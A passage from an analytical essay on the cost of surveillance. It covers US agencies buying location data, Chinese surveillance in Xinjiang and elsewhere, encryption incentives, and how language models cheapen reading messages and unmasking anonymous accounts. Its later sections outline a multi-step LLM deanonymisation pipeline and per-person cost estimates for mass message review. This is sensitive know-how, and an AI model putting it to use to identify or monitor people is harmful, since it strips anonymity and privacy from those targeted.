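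Other brokers advertised military records for as little as one cent each in large orders. At that price, records on all of the roughly 1.3 million active-duty American personnel would cost about $13,000, close to what Poland paid to hack one person. The records would reveal far less than a hacked phone, but they would help a foreign intelligence service find officers with debts or a gambling habit.

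In 2024 Congress barred brokers from selling sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies they control. The Singapore purchases suggest that a front company elsewhere could still buy such data.

### Buying instead of asking a judge

Sherman and colleagues did not buy location data, although brokers offered it. Government contracts give a better idea of its price, and Resch collects examples of them.

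| Buyer | Seller | Purchase | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Service, 2019 | Babel Street | 12-month contract | over $600,000 |
| CBP, 2019 and 2020 | Venntel | Location data | over $2 million |
| CBP, 2020 | Babel Street | Renewed subscription | nearly $3 million |
| Iowa Air National Guard unit | Babel Street | One year of Locate X | just over $35,000 |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), 2025 | PenLink | Tools including Webloc, which tracks phones | $2.3 million |

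The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found more than 55,000 queries in CBP's logs for fiscal years 2019 and 2020. Dividing the value of the Venntel contracts by that number gives about $36 a query, and including the Babel Street contracts raises the figure to about $91. Both figures are rough because the contracts and the logs may not cover quite the same services or months. Once an agency has paid for a subscription, each additional query costs little beyond an analyst's time.

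Getting location data with a warrant costs more than a CBP query. In 2009 phone companies charged the police between $30 and $2,800 for four weeks of one phone's location. If preparing the warrant application takes ten hours at $50 an hour, an invented figure, the total is between $530 and $3,300, or roughly 6 to 90 times the price of a query.

At ten hours each, 55,000 warrants would have cost CBP another $27.5 million in staff time, which a large federal agency could afford. But CBP would also have had to show a judge probable cause each time. An officer searching for every phone that crossed a stretch of desert has no suspect yet, so many of those applications would have failed. The warrant requirement therefore limits surveillance even when an agency has enough money. A single geofence warrant can cover many phones, but a judge still reviews the request.

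CBP averaged about 14,000 queries every six months. By comparison, Google received almost 25,000 warrant requests for all kinds of user data in the first half of 2025, according to Bolts' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once Surveillance* (2026).

Controls inside the agencies were weak. The inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought location data without completing the privacy assessments their own rules required. One CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers. ICE told reporters in January 2024 that it had stopped using such data, then signed the PenLink contract in the autumn of 2025.

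In June 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released a report on "commercially available information" by a panel of senior advisers, who reached a similar conclusion about the intelligence agencies. *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023) summarises the panel's main finding, that the agencies were buying more and more sensitive data but did not know how much they had, what kinds or what they did with it. The panel observed that billions of people now carry smartphones that can track them, though no government could have forced them to carry tracking devices.

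In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators that the Bureau buys commercial data that can be used to locate Americans, and that the data had yielded "valuable intelligence". The Washington Times (2026) noted that this reversed what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023. According to *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights* (Wyden, 2026), Joshua Rudd, the nominee to lead the NSA, would not commit at his confirmation hearing to the agency's past policy of not buying Americans' location data.

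### Whether Chatrie reaches purchases

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned records that the government had compelled a company to hand over. When Resch wrote, after the *Chatrie* ruling, no court had squarely decided whether buying similar records is a search. Agencies argue that purchases are different because the seller is willing. ICE also argued in a legal memo that broker data carries advertising IDs instead of names or phone numbers. Senator Tom Cotton has defended the FBI's purchases by arguing that the data is for sale to others.

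*Chatrie* weakens the argument that people give up their rights by letting a company record their location. It would be strange if the police needed a warrant for two hours of Google's records but could buy years of similar data without one. The government's best reply is that the Fourth Amendment restrains the state and leaves private companies free to sell the data. That explains why a broker may sell it, but doesn't settle whether the government may buy it to avoid going to a judge. Cotton's point has some force against a ban on all purchases, but the government, unlike an advertiser who buys the data, can arrest people.

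Congress has not settled the question either. The House passed a bill in 2024 requiring a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require a warrant, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the renewal of Section 702, but that law lapsed in June 2026 without the reform. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) still urged Congress to act. In 2025, Montana passed its own restriction on government purchases. The FTC's order against Gravy and Venntel limits sales of sensitive location data but makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

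### Revenue, or power over people?

A firm could collect a great deal of data and gain only better-targeted ads. Apple provided a test in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone withholds its advertising ID. In the United States, the share of iPhone advertising traffic that companies could track fell from about 73 percent to 22 percent.

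*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared online shops that had relied heavily on Meta's advertising with shops that had relied on it less. Click-through rates on Meta advertisements designed to produce sales fell by 37 percent. The more dependent shops lost between 8 and 40 percent of their revenue relative to the others, depending on the estimation method, and smaller shops bore most of the loss. Total sales across all shops may have fallen by less, because some customers may have bought from a competitor instead.

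A second study, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024), estimated that if Meta's advertisers lost data about people's activity outside Meta's services, their median cost of gaining a customer would rise from $38.16 to $49.93. Small advertisers would again suffer most. Two of the study's four authors worked for Meta at the time, but the result agrees with that of the independent study.

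The wider damage was smaller than the advertising industry had predicted. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* compared apps available on both Apple's and Google's stores and found that the number on Apple's store fell at first but quickly recovered. Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022, but its revenue fell by only about 1 percent that year, then rose by 16 percent in 2023.

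Apple appears to have gained. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that, by one measurement firm's estimate, Apple's own advertisements accounted for 58 percent of iPhone app downloads that came from advertising, up from 17 percent a year earlier. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2022) found that Apple's rules exempted some of its own tracking, and that some apps had found other ways to recognise a phone. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it introduced the prompt. The University of Hamburg's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* notes that the authority used Aridor and colleagues' findings to reject Apple's claim that advertisers had not suffered.

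These results show that tracking data is worth a lot of money, and that Apple had power over Meta while Meta's advertisers depended on both. They provide little evidence about power over the people being tracked. Personalised pricing is a more direct test, since a firm that knows how much somebody will pay could charge that person more.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised pricing with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website whose customers are employers. They varied the price at random, used the results to predict what each kind of customer would pay, and then tested prices based on those predictions. In their 2023 paper, personalised prices raised expected profit by 19 percent over the best single price. Customers as a group were worse off, but more than 60 percent of them paid less. The experiment used what customers had told ZipRecruiter about their own businesses when they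 signed up, so it did not need data from brokers.

Shops may use this ability less than they could. A 2018 study of 160 shopping websites in eight countries for the European Commission found no consistent evidence of personalised prices, though about three fifths of the sites changed the order of the offers they showed. That evidence is now old, and outsiders can easily miss a personal discount.

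Other buyers can do more harm. In 2024 the New York Times reported that General Motors had shared records of customers' speeding and braking with brokers, and that insurers used the brokers' reports to set premiums. One driver's premium rose by 21 percent. The priest lost his job, and people whom ICE locates may face deportation. The claim that watching people gives power over them is therefore much stronger for insurers, employers and governments than for a shop selling shoes.

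People can also lose privacy through data about others. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) cites research by Korganbekova and Zuber, who argue that firms can use data about people they can track to learn about similar people they can't.

### Why commerce got its encryption

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, offered an explanation for this in two short articles. The first, *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1* (2013), distinguishes cryptography for security from cryptography for privacy. The two use similar mathematics but involve different incentives. When a customer buys a book online, the customer, the shop and the bank all want to keep thieves from reading the card number. Privacy, however, often requires a company to install encryption that would stop it from using the data itself.

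Cryptographers had long known how to do this. In the early 1980s Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could learn which of them was richer without revealing how much money either had. The same approach can compute almost anything from two parties' secrets while revealing only the answer. Narayanan's team built a system that notified friends when they were near each other but hid their locations from the company running it.

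Few companies adopted such methods. In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2*, Narayanan (2013) argued that the hardest obstacle was economic, because companies made money by reusing personal data. He thought only regulation could change that. He also argued that ordinary programmers could not implement the methods safely, that users could not manage keys, and that a company could hardly advertise a location service that never learned anyone's location without sounding dishonest. He rejected the usual explanations that people don't want privacy and that the methods are too slow.

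Some of these obstacles have since shrunk. Narayanan wrote that ordinary users would accept encryption only if managing keys was "completely invisible", and WhatsApp has made key management invisible for billions of people. In 2020 Apple and Google released a system, much like his proximity project, that warned people when they had been near somebody with Covid-19. Phones swapped changing random codes by Bluetooth and checked for matches themselves, so no server had to learn where anyone had been.

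Companies made these changes where they could do without the data. WhatsApp did not depend on reading messages to sell advertisements, and Apple earns most of its money from devices and services. Little has changed in the advertising auctions, where personal data makes each sale more valuable. Narayanan's economic argument has therefore held up better than his technical one. Apple's prompt is a partial exception to his view of regulation, since Apple restricted tracking without a law requiring it. However, the restriction mainly limited other companies' revenue.

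### Encryption against the customer

Firms have readily adopted cryptography that protects them from their own customers. A streaming service encrypts a film and sends the key to a protected part of the viewer's device. That part decrypts and displays the film but is designed never to release the key or an unencrypted copy. Rogaway argued that conventional encryption favours ordinary people unless somebody builds an architecture around it to serve authority, and copy protection is one such architecture.

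Copy protection has an inherent weakness, because every customer's device must contain what is needed to decrypt the film. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from DVD-playing software and published DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. That one attack exposed almost every disc on sale. Film companies could still sue, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids Americans to bypass copy protection or distribute tools for doing so.

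Apple signs approved software with a private key, and each iPhone uses the matching public key to reject software without a valid signature. This keeps out a great deal of malware and helps make phones expensive to hack. It also lets Apple decide which apps most owners can install, what commission developers pay and whether apps must show the tracking prompt. Narayanan pointed out that cryptographers usually assume people control their own devices, which is no longer true of phones whose makers control the software and update it automatically.

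A government can use that control. In 2017 the Chinese authorities made Apple remove many VPN apps, which people use to get round internet censorship, from its app store in China. Most iPhone owners there had no other practical way to install them.

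## Surveillance in China: cameras, software and informants

Removing VPN apps is a small part of what the Chinese government does to control what people read and say. It also watches them with facial-recognition cameras, databases of phones and identity cards, and millions of informants. China is therefore a good test of whether automation replaces human watchers and whether it strengthens the government that pays for it. The police publish little about how their systems work, so much of the best evidence comes from purchasing records, local yearbooks and a police app that outsiders reverse-engineered.

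### The platform in Xinjiang

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in China's north-west. In late 2016 the government began detaining them en masse, holding up to a million in "political education" camps. The police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data on everyone in the region and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app for the organisation without logging in or connecting to the servers. This revealed the app's instructions to officials, but much of the report's account of the central system is inferred.

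Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones record where people go, and the platform also draws on records of electricity use, fuel purchases and parcels. Officials type in the rest of the data after questioning people at home, in the street or in the camps. They record details such as a person's blood type, height and the colour of the family car, and the platform links all the data to the person's identity number.

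The rules for flagging people appear to be simple. For example, the platform prompts an officer to investigate if a car's driver is not its registered owner. It also flags people who use an unusual amount of electricity, leave their home district without permission or stay abroad "too long". One list in the app marks 36 types of people for special attention, including unofficial imams, people who seldom use their front door and people who have given up their smartphones. Avoiding surveillance is therefore a reason for suspicion. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced analysis.

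After the platform flags somebody, people do most of the work:

1. An officer receives an "investigative mission" with the person's name, address, identity number and phone number.
2. The officer questions the person or relatives about, for instance, why they moved or whom they know abroad.
3. In some missions the officer also searches the person's phone for VPNs, unusual software and forbidden videos.
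4. The officer enters the answers in the app and notes whether the person seems suspicious enough for the police to investigate further.

From 2014, Xinjiang also sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and watch people in their homes. That is one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims, not counting the police, which is close to East Germany's ratio of Stasi staff and informants to inhabitants. The comparison is rough because the officials had other duties and may not all have served at once. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were red.

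The platform made it easy to notice people but not to investigate them, since an officer had to visit the home of each person it flagged. It still let the government check a whole population's electricity use or travel for anything unusual, which informants could not do. Some of the people it flagged ended up in the camps. This is strong evidence that surveillance gives a state power over people, although the state could use the information this way only because it had camps and no independent courts.

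### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of the whole country, is a better test of whether the technology prevents opposition. It matches news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records from the same places and dates. Those records include some 28,000 police and security contracts with facial-recognition companies.

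The police buy more facial recognition where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused unrest. To avoid this, the economists relied on local weather, which helps determine whether unrest breaks out in a particular place when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations.

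The economists first asked how the police responded to unrest. About 18 more events of unrest over three months in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, led to roughly 0.7 more facial-recognition contracts in the following quarter. That increase in unrest is one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies. The estimate was about 1.3 contracts when the economists used only unrest that the weather predicted.

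They then found that weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police already had more of the technology. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut this effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

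The evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. In two of the four versions of the main estimate, the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than economists usually prefer. The estimates also imply that, in average weather, places with more cameras and facial recognition had somewhat more unrest, possibly because police buy the equipment after unrest. The study therefore shows that unrest in these places responded less to the weather, but not how many protests the technology prevented. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

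Police recruitment provides their most direct evidence of automation replacing people. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This suggests that software did some of the monitoring, while people still had to deal with what it found.

The purchases also helped the companies. In the two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About half were for commercial customers. Such companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting as companies whose first contracts in similar places came from other public bodies. The number of products is a poor measure of their quality, and the study could not establish whether facial recognition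 had drawn talent and money away from other kinds of research. Still, if one police force's purchase helps pay for software that others can use, it lowers the fixed cost of surveillance for the next buyer.

### What better information did to repression

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance leads dictatorships to repress their opponents rather than to learn what people want and provide it. A dictatorship that cannot tell its determined opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied has to buy general goodwill with welfare and public services. Once it can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

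Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase combined population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at places such as hotels and railway stations. If a blacklisted person booked a ticket to Beijing to complain to the government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005. Xu used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in spending in those prefectures' counties with the change elsewhere.

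Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 11.6 percent more in the counties with the system. Allowing for each county's past spending reduced the estimate to 3.6 percent, and a third method gave 6.9 percent. The central government paid for most of the system, so the price of the equipment does not fully explain the increase. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in these counties than in others. However, the ministry had commended the 40 prefectures for excellent work, so their police may have differed from other forces in ways that also affected spending.

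The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Xu studied it using a list of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission. Each pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year. The average for all counties was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. This adds up to only about 60 more recorded prisoners a year, but the list contains only cases that human rights groups learned about, so the real number was probably higher. By 2017 the pilot counties were no longer detaining more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most activists, or that people had learned to hide.

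Surveillance may also change how ordinary people behave, even when no one is arrested. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it.

Xu found that better surveillance was accompanied by more spending on security, which seems to conflict with the fall in police recruitment. Both findings could be right. Xu's spending figures end in 2007, before facial recognition was widely used. A system that finds more opponents also gives police, prosecutors and courts more work, even if it needs fewer officers on patrol.

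### Pei's case for labour

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues that surveillance in China depends mainly on people and party organisation, which he thinks accounts of cameras and algorithms miss. The Communist Party has nearly 100 million members and branches in universities, villages and state companies, so it can spread the work of surveillance among people who have other jobs. Its "political-legal committees" coordinate them at every level of government.

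Pei worked mainly from local government yearbooks. The table's figures for informants and watch lists come from his interview with China Leadership Monitor (2024), and its figures for police come from an excerpt of *The Sentinel State* in The Diplomat (2024). The political police are a branch of the Ministry of Public Security. According to *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024), this branch and its local offices do most domestic political spying.

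| Group | Pei's estimate | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| General informants | 9.8 to 15.4 million | 0.7 to 1.1% |
| Uniformed police | about 2 million | 0.14% |
| Political police | about 100,000 | 0.007% |
| People on the two main watch lists | 7.3 to 12.7 million | 0.5 to 0.9% |

Informants make up about as large a share of the population as they did in East Germany, so automation has not made them obsolete. But Pei told WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024) that local reports show an average of 0.4 pieces of information per informant, which means that at least 60 percent supplied none. He thinks many people sign up because they are afraid to refuse, such as taxi drivers, who need their licences renewed every year. Most of the information was about public complaints, such as housing prices and unemployment, and only about 3 percent concerned known enemies of the state.

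Police separately recruit other informants, whose number is secret. *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024) reports that in one province about 10 percent of these informants infiltrated criminal gangs, dissident groups or underground churches, while 40 percent watched places such as stations and shopping malls. Cities also have paid "grid attendants", each responsible for roughly 1,000 residents.

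The most intensive surveillance takes a lot of labour. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. If all two million uniformed police did nothing else, they could watch 400,000 people this way, at most about 5 percent of those on the lists. Pei warns that the system could be overwhelmed if the share of the population causing trouble rose from 1 percent to 2 percent.

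The spending figures don't show how much of the surveillance machines do. China's domestic security spending rose 24-fold between 1991 and 2020, WBUR reported, or about 12 percent a year. Official accounts put public security spending at about 1.4 trillion yuan in 2020, or roughly $140 per inhabitant, but that includes ordinary policing, courts and prisons. Pei told Cheung that local governments pay 85 percent of the domestic security budget and that advanced equipment doesn't save them money, because cameras need constant cleaning, repairs and upgrades.

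Pei's own account of the protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022 shows why the technology matters. Most of the protesters were not on the watch lists, so the system did not predict the protests. Many wore masks to defeat facial recognition but brought their phones, and the police used location data to find out who had been there, then visited them. Detectives found Chatrie in much the same way, but the Chinese police did not need a judge's approval. They could not have compiled such a list of those present by recruiting informants afterwards, however many they recruited.

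The two accounts conflict less than Pei's criticism of the "media hype" suggests. Machines cheaply record where nearly everyone goes, while people recruit informants, knock on doors and follow the few whom the state cares most about. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, similarly describe how digital technology and grassroots organisations have merged. Pei is right that labour remains essential to control. But he extrapolates his estimates of informants from local reports, and officials had reason to recruit people in name only, so the number of informants is a poor guide to how much they contribute.

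### Encryption under Chinese law

End-to-end encryption would hide little of what the Xinjiang platform collects, because cameras and electricity meters collect data without reading messages. But it would prevent companies from searching what people write to each other, and the main Chinese services don't offer it. WeChat, which has more than 1.3 billion users, encrypts messages only between the phone and the servers of its owner, Tencent. QQ, Tencent's older messaging service, also lacks end-to-end encryption.

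In 2020, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed that WeChat analysed files sent between accounts registered outside China and used them to expand the list of material it blocked for users registered in China. Its researchers tested this by sending politically sensitive files between such foreign accounts.

Chinese law makes end-to-end encrypted services risky to run, though it does not ban them outright. The Counterterrorism Law of 2015 requires telecommunications and internet companies to give the police and state security agencies technical interfaces and help with decryption. An early draft would also have made companies hand over their encryption keys, but legislators dropped this requirement after foreign governments and companies objected. Unlike CALEA, the 2015 law has no exemption for companies that don't hold the keys. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since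 2017, requires providers to check users' real identities and assist security agencies.

China's Cryptography Law of 2020 requires special cryptographic protection for state secrets. It allows companies and citizens to use commercial encryption, though some products are subject to testing and trade rules. The law does not remove the existing duty to help with decryption.

Foreign services that could not or would not comply have mostly disappeared from China. The government blocked Telegram in 2015, WhatsApp in 2017 and Signal in 2021, and in April 2024 it ordered Apple to remove all three from its Chinese app store. Apple's iMessage still works, but since 2018 a state-owned company has operated iCloud for customers in mainland China, and the encryption keys are stored there. The authorities may therefore be able to obtain messages saved in an ordinary iCloud backup.

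In Xinjiang, just having an encrypted app could be dangerous. The police app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage and many VPNs. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them it had come with the phone, which he had bought abroad. She sent a receipt when they asked for one, but soon afterwards they took him to a camp.

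Encryption that few people use can make surveillance cheaper by showing the police whom to investigate. If WeChat encrypted messages by default, using an encrypted app would no longer set anyone apart, and messages could no longer be searched on Tencent's servers.

This evidence does not show how much the lack of encryption has strengthened the Chinese government. The government also draws power from its control of the courts, the press and the police, and the studies of cameras and databases did not compare places with and without encrypted messaging. The government's efforts to block encrypted apps suggest that it considers them a threat, but it also blocks foreign newspapers and social networks that have nothing to do with encryption. Encrypted messages also would not have hidden the location of the protesters' phones in 2022.

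### Language models and exports

Recent leaks suggest that the authorities or their contractors want to automate more of the reading. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on an unsecured database of 133,000 examples for a language model that would detect politically sensitive writing, including complaints about corrupt police. The database was evidently for censorship, but its owner was unknown. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that China was developing tools to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages. These tools could greatly reduce the cost of review because far fewer censors can read those languages than Chinese.

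OpenAI has found similar plans among its own users. In October 2025 it reported banning a user who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had built it. In February 2026 it described another account, linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user had kept notes on a campaign to intimidate critics abroad. The campaign apparently employed hundreds of people, so language models had not yet replaced its staff.

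Other governments can buy some of this technology. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies. In September 2025 journalists and human rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents belonging to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet monitoring and censorship systems. Its customers included Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. One screen showed the system monitoring 81 million connections at once in Myanmar. Such a system cannot read properly encrypted connections, but it can detect and block many VPNs.

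Pei told China Leadership Monitor that buyers of Chinese equipment will not get China's degree of control, because they cannot import the Communist Party and its informants. His argument seems right for following dissidents through a city, but it applies less to monitoring the internet, where a government that controls the main networks can block a VPN for everyone without informants.

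## Language models and the cost of reading what is collected

Before language models, software could sort stored messages but could not interpret them, so people had to review the results. A keyword search for "bomb" returns messages about films, football and bath products, and misses anyone who refers to a bomb by another word. Link analysis, such as the NSA's tracing of phone contacts, could turn up 420,000 numbers from one query. An analyst spending a minute on each would need three and a half years of full-time work.

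Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective who puts you under surveillance reports where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought, while one who spies on you reports what you said. Computers made it cheap to produce the first kind of report on everybody, but the second still needed people to listen, even when NSO's spyware collected the material. Language models can summarise an hour-long meeting or sort millions of conversations by topic, so Schneier expected mass spying to follow mass surveillance. A government could then ask who was planning to attend a protest, or find an organisation's leaders by looking for people whose instructions others pass on.

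The distinction is slightly oversimplified, because someone also has to interpret records of movements, a cost that Bankston and Soltani's tracking table left out. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) still described mass spying as about to begin. Experiments on public posts indicate what models can already do.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer facts that people had not stated outright. The team gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit accounts and asked for attributes such as the writer's age, location, occupation and income. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre typical of Melbourne. The best model, GPT-4, matched the answers of careful human readers about 85 percent of the time on its first guess. Those readers worked from the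 same comments and may sometimes have been wrong. The team estimated that GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as a person and took 1/240 of the time.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could go beyond knowing someone's job and city to finding their name. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. One model summarised each user's posts, and another removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person.

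The agent identified 226 people correctly (67 percent), named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Lermen and colleagues think the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they did not time any investigators. An investigator who took four hours at $50 an hour would cost $200, which is 50 to 200 times as much as the agent.

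People who publish their real names are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. The team therefore also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine. It got two wrong and refused or gave up on the other 22. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the count is less certain.

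A further experiment matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts without searching the web:

1. A model summarised what each account revealed about its owner's life.
2. Software turned each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries had similar numbers, and found the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A cheap model chose the likeliest of the 100, and a more capable one checked that choice.
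4. The second model stated how confident it was, and the system gave no answer below a chosen level of confidence.

The table shows how many people each method found when 90 or 99 percent of its answers had to be right. The older method compares fixed attributes such as employers and cities. It is adapted from one researchers used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings.

| Method | Found, if 90% of answers are right | Found, if 99% are right |
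|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search plus a reasoning model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Adding more candidate accounts protected people only modestly. As the number of accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people found at the 90 percent standard fell from 68 to 55 percent. People gained more protection from writing less than from being among more accounts. In a separate test on Reddit film discussions, the system matched 48 percent of users who had mentioned ten or more films in both sets of posts, but only 3 percent of those who had mentioned just one.

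Lermen and colleagues point out that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the main change is in the cost. Anonymous writers had relied on the high cost of identifying them, the kind of practical obstacle that Surden compared to a right. Encryption cannot restore that obstacle because their posts are public.

### The price of reading a year of messages

Private messages already identify their senders, so the main cost is reading them. Companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of one. If someone sends and receives a total of 100 messages a day, averaging 15 words, and each message takes 30 tokens including the sender's name and the time, a year's messages come to about 1.1 million tokens. The model summarises each week's messages and then combines the 52 summaries. Instructions and rereading bring the input to about 1.2 million tokens.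 The estimate allows another 100,000 tokens for output, including any reasoning the provider charges for.

A person who spent four seconds on each of the 36,500 messages and ten hours writing notes would need about 50 hours. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, the work would cost $2,500.

The table uses the current prices of three models. The cheapest is Muse Ember, which Meta designed partly for extracting information and parsing long documents. Its rates come from EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). Muse Glimmer 30B is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its price is the lowest of four providers' prices in ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Glimmer 30B API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the most capable models on sale, and its price comes from Franzen's *Anthropic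 releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Reader | Price | One person for a year | 330 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | $0.10 in, $0.50 out per million tokens | $0.17 | $56 million |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | $0.25 in, $1.10 out | $0.41 | $135 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 in, $40 out | $13.60 | $4.5 billion |
| Human reader | $50 an hour | $2,500 | $825 billion |

Muse Glimmer is probably the best guide to the cost, because an intelligence agency would rather not send intercepted messages to a company's servers. Reading the messages with it would cost $135 million, little more than 1 percent of what American signals intelligence cost in 2012. The same work would take more than eight million human readers working full time. The East German system, scaled up to the same population, would have had about 5.5 million staff and informants.

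The assumptions could be badly wrong without changing this conclusion. Ten times as much text would cost only $1.4 billion. Photographs and voice calls would raise the cost, but the estimate counts most messages at least twice, once for the sender and once for each recipient.

Language models make messages cheaper to read but no easier to obtain. If an agency has to break into each phone at the $12,000 that Poland paid, replacing a human reader with a model cuts the total per phone from $14,500 to about $12,000. If the messages sit in readable form on a company's servers, the same change cuts the cost from $2,500 to less than a dollar. Cheap review therefore helps agencies most where there is no end-to-end encryption, and it makes encryption a more important barrier than it was when people had to read everything.

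### When almost everyone flagged is innocent

A summary is of little use to an agency unless it identifies particular people. Suppose one person in 100,000 is planning a terrorist attack, and a model correctly flags 99 percent of people with whatever trait the government wants to find and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These figures are invented and make the model look better than it would be in practice.

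| Trait | People who have it | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack (1 in 100,000) | 3,300 | 3,267 | 3.3 million | 0.1% |
| Planning to join a protest (1 in 100) | 3.3 million | 3.27 million | 3.27 million | 50% |
| Opposing the government (30 in 100) | 99 million | 98 million | 2.3 million | 98% |

A search for the attackers would flag about a thousand innocent people for each guilty one. Investigating each person flagged for a week would occupy about 66,000 investigators for a year and cost $6.6 billion, nearly 50 times as much as having Muse Glimmer read everybody's messages.

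An agency could first have a better model, Claude Fable 5.2, reread the messages of all 3.3 million flagged people for about $45 million. If it also wrongly flagged 1 percent, and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, only 33,000 innocent people would remain flagged. But both models may well wrongly flag the same joke, song lyric or piece of slang, so the improvement would be smaller.

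Lermen and colleagues report a result that seems to escape this problem, but they tested too few accounts to confirm it. They calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would identify 9 percent of the matchable people, and 90 percent of its answers would be correct. Among a million accounts, that means nine correct names and one wrong one. To measure such a low error rate, they would have needed to test millions of accounts that had no match, and they tested about 5,000. Even if the method made no mistakes on those, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,700, which would produce almost 600 wrong names alongside the nine correct ones. They do warn that their estimates vary widely when matches are rare.

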